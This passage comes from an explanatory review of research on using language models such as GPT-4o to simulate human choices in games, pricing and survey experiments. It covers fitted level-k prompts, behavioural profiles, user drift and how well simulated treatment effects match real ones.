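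In a similar test on sharing money, Manning and Horton took the three simulated players they had fitted on dictator games and gave them eight new games for three people. In one, the deciding player either keeps $1.00 and gives the other two $0.75 each, or keeps $0.50 and gives them $1.00 each. The average gap between the fitted players' choices and those of 494 participants was 0.206, compared with 0.259 for the baseline and 0.264 for players with irrelevant traits such as swimming ability. The fitted players did at least as well as both alternatives in five of the eight games.

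This is an improvement of about 21%. In the older two-stage games used for validation, the same players had cut the gap by 48% in one role and 67% in the other. A prompt can therefore help much less in a new setting than it did in validation.

### 1,500 games drawn at random

A handful of games chosen by the researchers leaves open how the prompts would do in other games. Manning and Horton therefore defined a whole family of games by six features:

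- the lowest number a player may choose, from 1 to 20
- the highest number, which is 5 to 20 above the lowest
- the size of the bonus, from 1 to 20 points
- the rule for guaranteed points, such as the chosen number plus one
- the rule for winning the bonus, with 11 possibilities
- a gap of 1 to 4, which four of the bonus rules use.

Combining these features produces a reported 883,320 distinct games. Some reward players for choosing the same number, some for undercutting, and some for making the sum of the two numbers even. In one game, players choose a number from 7 to 22 and receive that number plus one, and both get 2 extra points if their choices differ by more than 4. Choosing 22 is always best, because lowering the number enough to gain the bonus loses more points than the bonus adds, so a player who undercuts out of habit would do badly.

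Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random and assigned 4,500 Prolific participants to them, about three per game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. Everyone received $0.50, and 1% of participants also received a dollar for each point, which came to $23 on average. GPT-4o played each game 100 times as the baseline and 100 times with the fitted prompts in their original proportions. The researchers had fixed those prompts and proportions months earlier.

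#### How the comparison works

With three people per game, researchers can't estimate the full distribution of human choices in any one game. They can still ask how much probability each forecast gave to the choices people made. Manning and Horton averaged the logarithm of the ratio between two forecasts, first within each game and then across games:

Λ = (1/n) Σₛ (1/mₛ) Σⱼ log [P_fitted(yₛⱼ) / P_other(yₛⱼ)].

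Here n is the number of games, mₛ is the number of people who played game s, and yₛⱼ is person j's choice in that game. Against the baseline, Λ was 0.43. Since e^0.43 is about 1.54, the fitted mixture typically gave a person's choice a probability of about 15% where the baseline gave it 10%. The 1.54 is a geometric average of the ratios between the two probabilities. For example, if the mixture gave one choice three times the baseline's probability and another choice half of it, the average ratio would be √(3 × 0.5), or about 1.22.

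As with KL divergence, no forecast may give zero probability to something a person did. Manning and Horton therefore kept 80% of each forecast and spread the remaining 20% evenly over all allowed numbers.

They also compared the mixture with two theories. The first was Nash equilibrium. Many of the games have several equilibria, and one has 10,051 symmetric ones, so they selected one for each game using a version of Harsanyi and Selten's standard procedure. The second was the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong. In this model, level-0 players choose at random, and players at each higher level give the best reply to a mix of all the levels below them. The share of players at each level follows a Poisson distribution. They set its mean to 1.5, a value from earlier research, which puts about 22% of players at level 0 and 33% at level 1. Because the level-0 players already choose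 at random, Manning and Horton added no other randomness to this model. They had not preregistered this comparison, and another mean might have predicted better.

#### What the ratios mean

The fitted mixture assigned people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as the baseline did, 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model. These ratios depend on how much randomness is added to the forecasts.

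| Share spread evenly | Against baseline | Against Nash equilibrium | Against cognitive hierarchy | Against equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.95 | 2.52 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 1.74 | 1.85 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 20% (main result) | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| 30% | 1.41 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.24 |

The fitted mixture performs best in every case. Manning and Horton find it notable that its lead over the cognitive hierarchy model was larger than its lead over Nash equilibrium, but this is true only when they spread 20% or 30% of the probability evenly.

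The last column shows the results for a uniform forecast, which gives every allowed number the same probability. It scored worse than the fitted mixture but better than the baseline, Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the baseline often put most of its probability on one number. Much of the 1.54 therefore comes from the mixture being less confident when it was wrong. Its improvement over the uniform forecast is a ratio of only 1.22.

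The theories are better than the fitted mixture at predicting the single most popular choice. Of the participants, 30% chose the number that Nash equilibrium ranked first, compared with 29% for cognitive hierarchy, 24% for the mixture and 17% for the baseline. When Manning and Horton counted each forecast's top three numbers, the mixture moved slightly ahead of the theories, covering 53% of participants' choices.

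The experiment also can't show which part of the fitted prompts accounts for their better results. They again came with a request to reason first, and they also told the model that it was a human with "cognitive biases and heuristics". The baseline had neither. Manning and Horton did not test the rival mixtures on these games, or their ten strategic prompts with equal weights. Either comparison would have helped to show whether the fitted weights matter.

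Lee asks what the language model contributes to theory-guided prompts in general if researchers supply the theory. In these games, the language model can work out the first step from each game's rules, so the same ten prompts work without rewriting. With the ordinary level-k model, someone must instead specify what a level-0 player would do, which is easy in the 11–20 game but unclear when, for example, both players win a bonus by choosing the lowest number.

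### What the random sample supports

Drawing games at random works like polling voters at random. The average ratio in the sample estimates the average in the whole family, with an error that shrinks as the number of games grows. The games don't need to resemble one another, because large differences between them only widen the margin of error. For the comparison with the baseline, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.48 to 1.59.

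This holds even if GPT-4o had memorised some of the games. The family includes the original 11–20 game, which may well have been in the model's training data. If the model had memorised 1% of the family, a random sample of 1,500 would contain about 15 memorised games, and memorised games would affect the sample's average as much as the family's. A researcher who picks famous games by hand may end up with only memorised games and learn little about the rest. However, random sampling does not reveal how much of the success comes from memory, so the same ratio might not hold in a family with no memorised games.

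Because of an error in removing duplicates, the seven bonus rules that don't use the gap made up about 60% of the draws, although they account for only about 30% of the distinct games. Manning and Horton call this deviation from their intended draw very minor. The fitted mixture never did significantly worse than any competing forecast under any of the 11 rules, so correct weights probably wouldn't reverse the result, but they could change the exact ratios.

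The sample was drawn only from the family, so it contains no information about games outside it, such as dictator games, games with three players or several rounds, and games with numbers above 40. The estimate also applies only to people like these Prolific participants and to GPT-4o with these prompts. Because it is an average, it doesn't guarantee a good prediction for any particular game in the family. The fitted mixture beat the baseline in 71.5% of the sampled games, but this share is rough because each game had only about three players.

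Opinions of the approach differ. Marginal Revolution praised Manning and Horton's paper in a post titled *Pathbreaking paper on AI simulations of human behavior* (2025), but Manning and Horton thank Tyler Cowen, one of the blog's two authors, for funding. Lee objects that researchers can't infer from success on one task whether a simulation will work on another, because nobody has a measure of how similar two tasks are. Random sampling removes the need for such a measure within a family of games that the researchers have defined in advance, but Lee's objection still holds outside that family. Manning and Horton themselves say that no procedure can guarantee accuracy in entirely new settings without a complete and correct causal model of the behaviour.

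### Newer models

All of these simulations used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and is now several generations old. There seems to be no direct replication of the fitted prompts on a newer model. Na and colleagues reused 1,480 of the games with other models, but they were testing their own profiles. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) had four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, play games against opponents whose level of reasoning the prompt described. One of the games was a version of the 11–20 game with five players in a ring. This can test whether a model finds the best reply to a given opponent, but a model that always does so may be a poor stand-in for people.

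The weights would probably need refitting. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a study in which leading models guessed around 18 in the beauty contest, while people guessed around 37. If level-0 players guess 50, level-1 players guess 33 and level-2 players guess 22, so these models reasoned more deeply than people. The models that Gao and colleagues tested in the 11–20 game mostly reasoned less deeply than people. Weights that correct one model's habits in one game could therefore make another model's predictions worse.

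Teo's own experiments raise a further doubt about games with several rounds. In a ten-round public goods game, people's contributions fell over time, but those of six models from the Qwen 2.5 family stayed flat or rose at every model size. Manning and Horton measured only how people play a game the first time they see it, and a prompt such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker" does not describe how a player learns from earlier rounds.

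## Which descriptions of people still work when the rules change

Manning and Horton started from a theory and used human data to set the weights. A researcher who has records of what participants did can start from those records instead, but a single record fits several descriptions of the person. Someone who stops contributing halfway through a public goods game may be selfish, upset with the other players or confused about the rules. Na and colleagues developed a way to test which descriptions improve a simulation and whether they still do when other people play under other rules.

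They reused three collections of experiments:

- public goods games of several rounds, which varied in 14 ways, including the size of the group and whether players could talk to, reward or punish one another
- bargaining games in which three players traded chips, and each player knew only what the chips were worth to them
- money-request games from Manning and Horton's random sample.

Na and colleagues used part of each collection to build and choose the descriptions, then tested the chosen ones on the rest, which had different participants and different designs (exact combinations of rules and payoffs). For bargaining, they used games with two or three types of chip for the first step and games with four for the test. All three collections became public after the main models' training cutoffs, so those models are unlikely to have been trained on the results.

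### From a record to a profile

A behavioural profile lists a participant's tendencies and scores each one. Before running any simulations, Na and colleagues drew 57 candidate tendencies, which they call features, from the research literature: 30 for public goods, 20 for bargaining and seven for money requests. They wrote rules for what behaviour scores a 0, a 5 or a 10 and what counts as evidence. For instance, "Withdrawal after adverse peer behaviour" measures how sharply a player cuts their contributions after others give little or start a conflict.

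A language model then reads a participant's record together with these rules. It scores each feature from 0 to 10, rates its own certainty and gives the evidence for the score. A player who contributed 20, 20 and 18, and then 4 after two others gave nothing, might get an 8 for withdrawal. If the participant never had a chance to show a behaviour, or the record contains no direct evidence of it, the model leaves the feature out, because the simulation would treat a middling score as a fact about the person.

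One model scores a participant's choices to produce a profile, and a separate model uses that profile to play a new game. One participant in the money-request data could ask for 1 to 6 points, and both players earned an extra point if their requests differed by more than one. This participant asked for 6. The scoring model gave them 9 out of 10 for sensitivity to payoffs, because 6 guaranteed the most points. It gave no score for depth of strategic reasoning, because players at several levels of reasoning might have chosen 6. The simulating model then used this profile to play a game with requests from 17 to 23 and a 13-point bonus. It was instructed not to copy the earlier number.

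Nearly everyone in the money-request games made only one choice, so these profiles describe a kind of response rather than a person. Na and colleagues checked that the evidence fitted the definitions, but for most features they had no independent ratings to compare the scores with, so a score could be inaccurate for a participant and still improve the simulation.

### Adding features while they reduce error

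To decide what a profile should contain, Na and colleagues used forward feature selection, a standard statistical procedure:

1. Run the simulation with each feature on its own and compare the outcomes with the human outcomes in the learning data. Start the profile with the feature that gives the lowest error, provided it does better than no profile.
2. Try adding each remaining feature to the current profile.
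3. Keep the addition that reduces the error most and repeat step 2. Stop when no addition helps.

For bargaining and money requests, they divided the learning data in two, used profiles from one half to simulate the other, and then swapped the halves. A feature d could join the current profile A only if it reduced the error L in both comparisons f,

L_f(A ∪ {d}) < L_f(A) for every f,

and also in the combined data. This rule excluded features that helped by luck in one half. Adding a preference for simple exchange ratios, for example, reduced the combined error in bargaining but raised it in one of the two comparisons, so it stayed out.

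The procedure stopped after two features in every kind of game.

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Withdrawal after adverse peer behaviour | Understanding of the rules |
| Bargaining | Proposing large packages of chips | Searching for trades that benefit both sides |
| Money requests | Sensitivity to payoffs | Following the instructions |

Features supported by the literature did not always help. The public goods simulations were less accurate with a description of how readily a player made promises about future contributions than with no profile.

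The evidence for stopping at two bargaining features is fairly weak. Some tests of a third compared only a few groups, so a useful feature could easily have failed by chance. Adding features one at a time can also miss two that help only when used together.

### The alignment score

The three kinds of game have different outcomes, so Na and colleagues put the results on a common scale:

S = 100 × (D_guess − D) / (D_guess − D_people).

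D is the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human outcomes. D_guess is the same distance for an uninformed guess, such as choosing among the permitted requests at random. D_people is the expected distance between two human samples of the available sizes. A simulation scores 0 if it does as well as the guess, and 100 if it comes as close to the human outcomes as a second human sample would. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100.

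In public goods, the outcome is the group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what it would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everybody contributed everything. The uninformed guess is 0.5 for every group. Its distance from the human outcomes was 0.2585, the expected distance between two human samples was 0.0907, and the distance with the one-feature profile was 0.1486. The score is therefore

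100 × (0.2585 − 0.1486) / (0.2585 − 0.0907) = 65.5.

A score of 100 would not mean a perfect match. The final test had 250 public goods games across 40 designs, or about six per design, and two human samples that small can differ considerably.

### Results under new rules

| Alignment score | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| One feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
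| Two features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| Full profile | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |

A single feature improved the simulation substantially in every kind of game. In public goods games, the gain over no profile was 66.5 points (95% interval 42.3 to 79.5). The full profile did clearly worse than the single feature only in bargaining, and even there the result depended on how much the rules changed. When Na and colleagues redivided the bargaining data so that both parts contained games with two, three and four types of chip, the full profile scored 81.0, against 67.8 for the best single feature and 52.5 for no profile.

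The general-purpose personas came from three sources: a collection of invented Americans, summaries of the people behind Toubia's digital twins, and voter backstories like those of Argyle and colleagues. Reweighting them to fit the learning data reduced the error in money requests by 25 to 35%, but the error was still larger than with the one-feature profile.

The behavioural profiles had a considerable advantage in this comparison because they described people who had played the same kind of game and included some of those people's moves as evidence. Each public goods profile also came from a game with the same options for talking, rewarding and punishing as the game being simulated, and each money-request profile came from a game with the same type of bonus rule. The new designs therefore changed details such as group size, permitted requests and payoffs more than they changed the basic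 situation. Na and colleagues did not test a prompt containing the complete record, so it is unclear whether condensing the record into scores helps or loses information.

Prompt length may explain a small part of the gains, but not the rest. In the money-request games, irrelevant text of the same length about a person's skills, interests and career goals reduced the error by 0.021. Descriptions of sensitivity to payoffs reduced it by 0.102, about five times as much.

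Na and colleagues also checked whether the features that helped most during learning helped most in the final test too. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.884 for public goods, 0.768 for bargaining and 0.893 for money requests. Features that helped more in the earlier experiments therefore generally helped more under the new rules.

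The public goods correlation comes mostly from the split between useful and useless features. The same 11 of the 19 features filled the top 11 places both times, and most of them concern how much a player contributes and when. The other eight concern messages, rewards and punishment. Within the top 11, the rank correlation is only about 0.55. Withdrawal after other players behave badly, which ranked first in learning, fell to fifth, just behind the player's typical level of contribution. The experiment therefore gives good reason to describe how people contribute, but little reason to think that withdrawal is the key to their behaviour.

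### Right on average, wrong in each game

Na and colleagues pooled the money requests from all game designs with the same type of bonus rule before comparing simulated requests with human ones. A simulation can match the pooled human requests while getting every individual game wrong.

Suppose players in two games ask for 9 or 10 points and, as in the 11–20 game, get a bonus for undercutting the other player. The bonus is 1 point in game A and 20 points in game B. People mostly ask for 10 in game A, where undercutting gains them nothing, and for 9 in game B.

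| Share asking for 10 | Game A | Game B | Both games pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Simulation with a profile | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Simulation without a profile | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the two games are pooled, the simulation with a profile matches the human distribution exactly, with a Wasserstein distance of 0, and the one without a profile is 0.5 points off. But the profile leads the model to predict that people ask for more when the bonus is larger, and they actually ask for less. When the games are measured separately, the distance with a profile is 0.8 in both. Without a profile, it is 0.1 in game A and 0.9 in game B, an average of 0.5. By this measure, the simulation without a profile is better, although it misses the effect of the bonus completely.

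The real results reversed in the same way. When Na and colleagues scored each money-request design separately, the average distance, as a share of the range of permitted requests, was 0.271 without a profile, 0.319 with one feature and 0.320 with the full profile. Predictions were also better without a profile on a second measure, based on the probability assigned to each human choice. The score of 73.5 is therefore no evidence that the profile helps to predict how people respond to a particular change in the payoffs.

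Na and colleagues simulated only one request for each design, so we can't conclude from their results that profiles make such predictions worse. Using a single request penalises varied answers even when people's answers vary just as much. If people choose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often, a model that always answers 3 is 1.2 away from a person's choice on average, while a model that draws its answers from the same distribution as people is 1.6 away. A fairer test would run each design many times, as Manning and Horton did when they found that their own prompts helped game by game.

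This objection applies less to the public goods result because Na and colleagues compared outcomes within each of the 40 exact designs. They grouped the bargaining games by which of two sets of private chip values the players had.

### Moving to a different kind of game

Na and colleagues next used profiles from one kind of game to simulate another. Profiles from public goods and from bargaining both improved the money-request simulations, at least on the pooled measure. Profiles from money requests made the public goods simulations worse. The one-feature profile scored −68.0, compared with −1.0 for no profile, and adding the second feature raised the score only to −43.4. The bargaining profile raised the public goods score, but not by enough to rule out chance. Profiles from the other two games made no clear difference to the bargaining simulations.

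Na and colleagues suggest that some records contain more information than others. A public goods record covers many rounds of contributions and messages, whereas a money-request record usually contains one number. The meaning of the feature may also matter. In a public goods game, each player usually earns most by contributing nothing. A model given "payoff and incentive sensitivity: 9/10" may therefore stop contributing, although the participant had shown only that they could pick a sensible number in the money-request game.

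A model may also apply the same description more strongly in one game than in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this with three models and no human participants. The models played three games in which choices affected their own earnings, a partner's earnings and the environment:

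- a public goods game
- a collective-risk game, in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a loss
- a shared-resource game, in which heavy use by one player reduces the returns for both.

Abels and colleagues used the models' choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each outcome, allowing for short-sighted planning and random mistakes. When the prompt described someone who cared only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment should have been 1. It averaged 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in that game, or their choices in it may be weaker evidence of what they valued.

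Estimates from the collective-risk game carried over best. For all three models and on all six measures of accuracy, they predicted choices in each of the other two games better than estimates from the remaining game did. This may be because contributing in the collective-risk game costs money, as in the public goods game, and restraint can prevent a shared loss, as in the shared-resource game. Questionnaire-style choices were a poorer guide to behaviour in the games. Without a persona, the models' answers to such questions gave a partner's earnings about as much weight as their own, but their choices in the games gave a partner's earnings almost none. Asking a model about its preferences is therefore not enough to check whether a persona will work in a game.

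### Changing the model

The best description depends on the models that write and use it. Na and colleagues repeated the selection with different combinations of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, and the selected features changed every time. For public goods, the procedure selected how much a player's contributions varied, or how much the player typically contributed. For money requests, it selected four features when GPT-5.1 ran the simulation. One of them, how well a player allows for uncertainty about the other player's choice, had ranked last in the main analysis.

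Simulations with selected profiles still had a lower error than those with no profile in all nine combinations of models and games, and clearly so in eight. But the benefit was sometimes much smaller with GPT-5.1 as the simulator. In money requests, GPT-5.1 scored 57.2 without a profile and 76.3 with one, while GPT-5-mini scored 12.2 without one. In bargaining, GPT-5.1 scored 91.6 without a profile and 95.2 with one, too small a difference to be conclusive with so few groups. In public goods, it still did worse than the uninformed guess unless it had a profile.

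Jackson and colleagues found that how traits affect choices is more stable than which traits fit best. They measured how each of their five traits changed GPT-4.1's choices in ten game roles, then repeated this with four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The newer models' patterns of effects correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.83 to 0.88. The two findings are compatible because, when several features are almost equally useful, as in public goods, a small change in how a model responds can change which one fits best, even though each feature still shifts behaviour in roughly the same direction.

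### Following the same person

Na and colleagues tested whether a description carries over from one population to another. Predicting what a particular person will do in a different game is a separate problem that requires data on people who played both games.

Short descriptions again did well when Jackson and colleagues left out one game role at a time. Descriptions with one or two traits gave the best predictions in seven of the ten roles. Depending on the role, the lowest error was 0.94 to 1.24 times that of the machine-learning model used for comparison. For 448 of the 1,734 participants, no combination of the traits brought the model's average error within 10% of the available range, even when the researchers used all of a person's games to find the best fit.

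Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that task's instructions and the person's record in another task. They collected over 260,000 decisions from about 600 people, who each did several of 12 tasks, including gambles, learning from rewards, judging categories and sharing money.

Asano and colleagues replaced each person's record with someone else's to check whether the model was using information about the individual. Predictions became slightly worse in all four groups of tasks. In tasks about risk and delay, the model gave people's actual choices about 7% more probability with their own record than with another person's. In tasks about categories and estimation, the difference was under 1%.

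The benefit was smaller still for unfamiliar tasks. Asano and colleagues compared the model with their version of Centaur, which had learned only from people doing single tasks. When a task was left out of this training entirely, the model predicted it slightly better than Centaur in nine of 12 cases and slightly worse in three. Prompting alone did not work here either, as two ordinary Qwen models with no training on human choices made worse predictions when the prompt included numerical summaries of a person's tendencies. These were small models, and the test concerned individual choices, whereas Na and colleagues compared whole populations.

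## Simulating an experiment by changing one part of the prompt

A simulated population can match people on average and still react differently from them when something changes, as happened with Na and colleagues' pooled money requests. Many studies aim only to find out how people would react to a change. A shop may want to know how many customers it would lose by raising a price, or a health agency which of two messages would persuade more people to get vaccinated. Both need to estimate a treatment effect, the difference in outcome caused by changing one thing.

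### From two prompts to a treatment effect

A simulated experiment copies a randomised one. The researcher writes two prompts that differ in a single passage, runs each many times and subtracts one average answer from the other:

τ̂ = Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀.

Ȳ₁ is the average answer with the changed passage and Ȳ₀ is the average without it. Suppose the model's answer is to buy a box of cereal in 300 of 500 runs when it costs $4, and in 260 of 500 runs when it costs $5. The estimated effect of the higher price is −8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to −2. This interval covers only the chance variation in the model's answers to these two prompts, so more runs would narrow it without showing how well the model represents shoppers.

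Experiments with people need random assignment because each person usually sees only one version. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. In a simulation, the same persona can receive both versions, but this gives a better comparison only if the persona stays the same person in both.

Predicting people's answers well also doesn't guarantee predicting effects well. If 70% of people choose option A under one condition and 75% under the other, a program that always answers A is right 72.5% of the time but shows no effect. Gui and Toubia (2023) report in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that the digital twins built by Toubia's group predicted individual answers accurately in 11 behavioural economics experiments but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

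### What else changes with the price

Gui and Toubia tested the method on pricing. They chose a top-selling product from each of 40 categories of groceries and household goods, and set 11 prices for each product, from zero to twice the regular price. They asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a customer who sees the product in a grocery store, and asked 50 times at each price whether the customer would buy it. For comparison, 991 US adults answered the same kind of question about all 40 products, with a randomly drawn price for each product.

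People bought less as the price rose, but the model's simulated purchases first increased and then decreased. This pattern remained when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which probably appears rarely in the training data.

They then had the model fill in blanks about the rest of the scene. When the product's current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. These things may well go together in real shops, and the model learned from text about real shops. But raising today's price in an experiment cannot change what a customer paid last month.

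Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The product costs $8. Do you buy it?" can mean two things:

- P(buy | price = 8) is the chance of a purchase when the price happens to be $8, perhaps because the shop is expensive.
- P(buy | do(price = 8)) is the chance of a purchase when someone sets the price to $8 and leaves everything else alone.

An experiment measures the second. If the two values differ, no model can give both correctly from the same prompt, so using a more capable model does not remove the ambiguity.

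This can make simulated demand rise with price. In an invented example, half of a shop's customers are affluent and half are careful spenders, and both groups buy less when the price doubles. But the model simulates mostly affluent customers when the price is high.

| | Price $4 | Price $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent customers who buy | 80% | 60% |
| Careful spenders who buy | 40% | 10% |
| All real customers who buy | 60% | 35% |
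| Share of affluent customers that the model assumes | 30% | 90% |
| Simulated customers who buy | 52% | 55% |

Doubling the price loses the shop 25 percentage points of its buyers, while the simulation predicts a gain of three.

Some of the model's inferences may be legitimate. A real shopper who sees a high price may conclude that the product is good, and that conclusion is part of the price's effect. Inferences bias the estimate when they concern facts settled before the shopper saw the price, such as income or earlier purchases. Gui and Toubia asked about these facts and the purchase decision in separate prompts, so their results show that the model links price to such facts, but not how much of the strange demand curve comes from those links.

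### Checking whether the simulated person has changed

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, extended the objection to any simulated experiment, including long conversations. For example, a researcher might test two AI health coaches on a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the other keeps to generalities. To continue each conversation plausibly, the model may start writing as a serious athlete with the first coach and as someone less active with the second. If the simulated man reports being more satisfied with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the less active version of the man may be easier to please.

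Lin and colleagues call this user drift. If L is the stated part of the persona, X the whole person and a the treatment, the simulation's average outcome is

E[Y | a, L] = ∫ E[Y | a, X, L] p(X | a, L) dX.

In a randomised experiment, the last term would be p(X | L), because the treatment does not affect who takes part, but in the simulation the model infers who is speaking from text that includes the treatment.

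To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about a trait that the treatment could not change in real life, such as race. Epidemiologists call such a measure a negative control outcome. They compare the answers Z under the two treatments using the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | a = 1, L) − P(z | a = 0, L)|,

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the shop example, the assumed share of affluent customers moves from 30% to 90%, so the distance is 0.6. Lin and colleagues found signs of drift in several major families of open and commercial models.

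Small samples produce a distance above zero even without drift. A researcher can estimate the size of this effect by comparing two batches of answers to the same prompt. They will also detect drift only in the traits they ask about. If the simulated man becomes an athlete but his race stays the same, asking about his race won't reveal the change.

### Specifying more background

A partial remedy is to state the background, so that the model doesn't have to infer it. For each product, Gui and Toubia created 500 personas with demographic details. The average demand curve moved closer to the human one but still didn't match it.

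They next used Coca-Cola as an example and fixed its competitor's price in the prompt. The simulated customers now bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real demand falls gradually as the price rises, partly because many shoppers don't check the other price and partly because they care about other things, such as taste. Giving the competitor's price stopped the model from guessing it, but also made it the deciding factor. Psychologists use the term "focalism" for this excessive attention to whatever a description mentions.

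In ordinary data analysis, a researcher can control for a customer's income after the customer has made a decision, so the control can't affect the decision. In a simulation, the control has to go into the prompt, where it can affect the simulated decision. Varying the competitor's price across personas would smooth the demand curve, but the result would describe a mixture of shops rather than the one the researcher is interested in.

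Gui and Toubia measured this trade-off with data from the people on whom Toubia's digital twins were based, who had taken the same pricing survey. They began with 14 demographic facts in the prompt and added psychological measures in stages, including thriftiness, patience, financial literacy and personality, until it contained 30 items. The error fell with the first additions, then rose with later ones.

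Lin and colleagues choose the additions by their relevance to the treatment and the outcome. In the coaching example, their procedure would work like this:

1. Run the simulation with both coaches, and afterwards ask each simulated user how often he exercises.
2. Pool the answers from both conditions and draw one at random.
3. Add that answer to the persona and run both conditions again with the same persona.
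4. Repeat with other traits until the distance on the negative control falls below a chosen threshold.

Drawing from both conditions equally keeps the simulated users varied while preventing exercise habits from differing between the two coaches' users. Background chosen this way substantially reduced the bias, but less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes increased it. The procedure makes the two simulated groups more alike, but it doesn't make them more realistic, since the model supplies the exercise habits.

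### Telling the model about the experiment

Researchers usually don't tell participants in human experiments what is being varied, because people who know may give the answers they think the researchers want. Gui and Toubia argue that this practice, called blinding, does more harm than good in simulations. They instead tell the model that the price was "randomly and uniformly drawn" from a stated range, so a high price isn't evidence about the shop. They also tell it that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the others.

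Unblinding reduced the error for every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. Gui and Toubia also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the human survey, with and without the explanation, and tested it on a group of products left out of the training. In one version they added Amazon purchase records, which contain no decisions not to buy. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people who would buy.

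| Further training | Error with blinded questions | Error with unblinded questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blinded | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, unblinded | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blinded | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded | 0.145 | 0.120 |

The original model with blinded questions did worse than a forecast of 50% for every product and price, which can never be wrong by more than 0.5. Unblinding the questions helped, but human data helped far more. The explanation helped most when the training data included the misleading Amazon records, perhaps because it showed the model which kind of data the question was about.

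More than one thing changes between the two prompts, which is the same flaw Gui and Toubia found in pricing simulations. The blinded prompt calls the model a customer, while the unblinded one calls it "an expert in predicting customer behavior". The price range also reveals the regular price, which is exactly in the middle. Some of the improvement may come from asking for a forecast or from the extra information, rather than from stating that the price is random.

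A model prompted to forecast purchases as an expert no longer simulates a shopper whose habits carry over from one decision to the next. Describing the experimental design in the prompt may also lead the model to produce the textbook result, a demand curve that slopes downwards, even for a product where real customers behave differently. A researcher can check for this only with human data.

### Seventy survey experiments

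Simulated experiments sometimes work despite these problems. In the most prominent test, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative US samples, covering 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of the material, then compared its average responses across conditions.

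The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper from the same project (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects, and 0.90 for studies that were unpublished and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The *Nature* article also reports high correlations for studies that nobody had published or posted by the training cutoff. Memory of published results therefore can't be the main reason the predictions succeeded.

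The predicted effects were systematically too large, at around twice the real size according to a commentary on the study by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. A researcher who uses such predictions to plan a human experiment will recruit too few participants, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Someone who expects an effect of 6 percentage points when the true effect is 3 will recruit about a quarter of the people required. The size of the error also differs between models. According to *LLMs in the Lab*, all the models tested got the direction of human effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size.

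Ashokkumar and colleagues also collected 15 megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome, with a total of 606 effects. The correlations were lower for these studies, though comparable with those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason is that interventions with the same purpose, such as 20 messages about vaccination, differ less in their effects than experiments on unrelated subjects, so they are harder to rank. People commonly use these simulations to choose between similar messages.

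Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore present the method as an aid for pilot testing, choosing which interventions to try, and finding published effects that need replication.

### Effects that appear where people showed none

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, looked at published effects that were statistically significant in people and at published effects that were not. They drew on experiments from five leading psychology and management journals in which participants read a short scenario and answered questions about it, a format that suits a language model. They left out studies that depended on personal experiences, physical behaviour or group interaction, so their results are no guide to such studies.

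The first version of the study used GPT-4 to simulate 154 experiments, with 1.5 times as many participants as the originals. Of 417 main effects that were significant in people, 317, or 76%, were also significant and in the same direction in the simulation. The same was true of 47% of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Replication rates were lower for studies of race, ethics and other sensitive subjects. Among the effects that were not significant in people, 72% were significant in the simulation. Hullman and colleagues report that in the later version, which covers 156 studies and several models, up to 81% of main effects were reproduced and up to 83% of null effects became significant, depending on the model.

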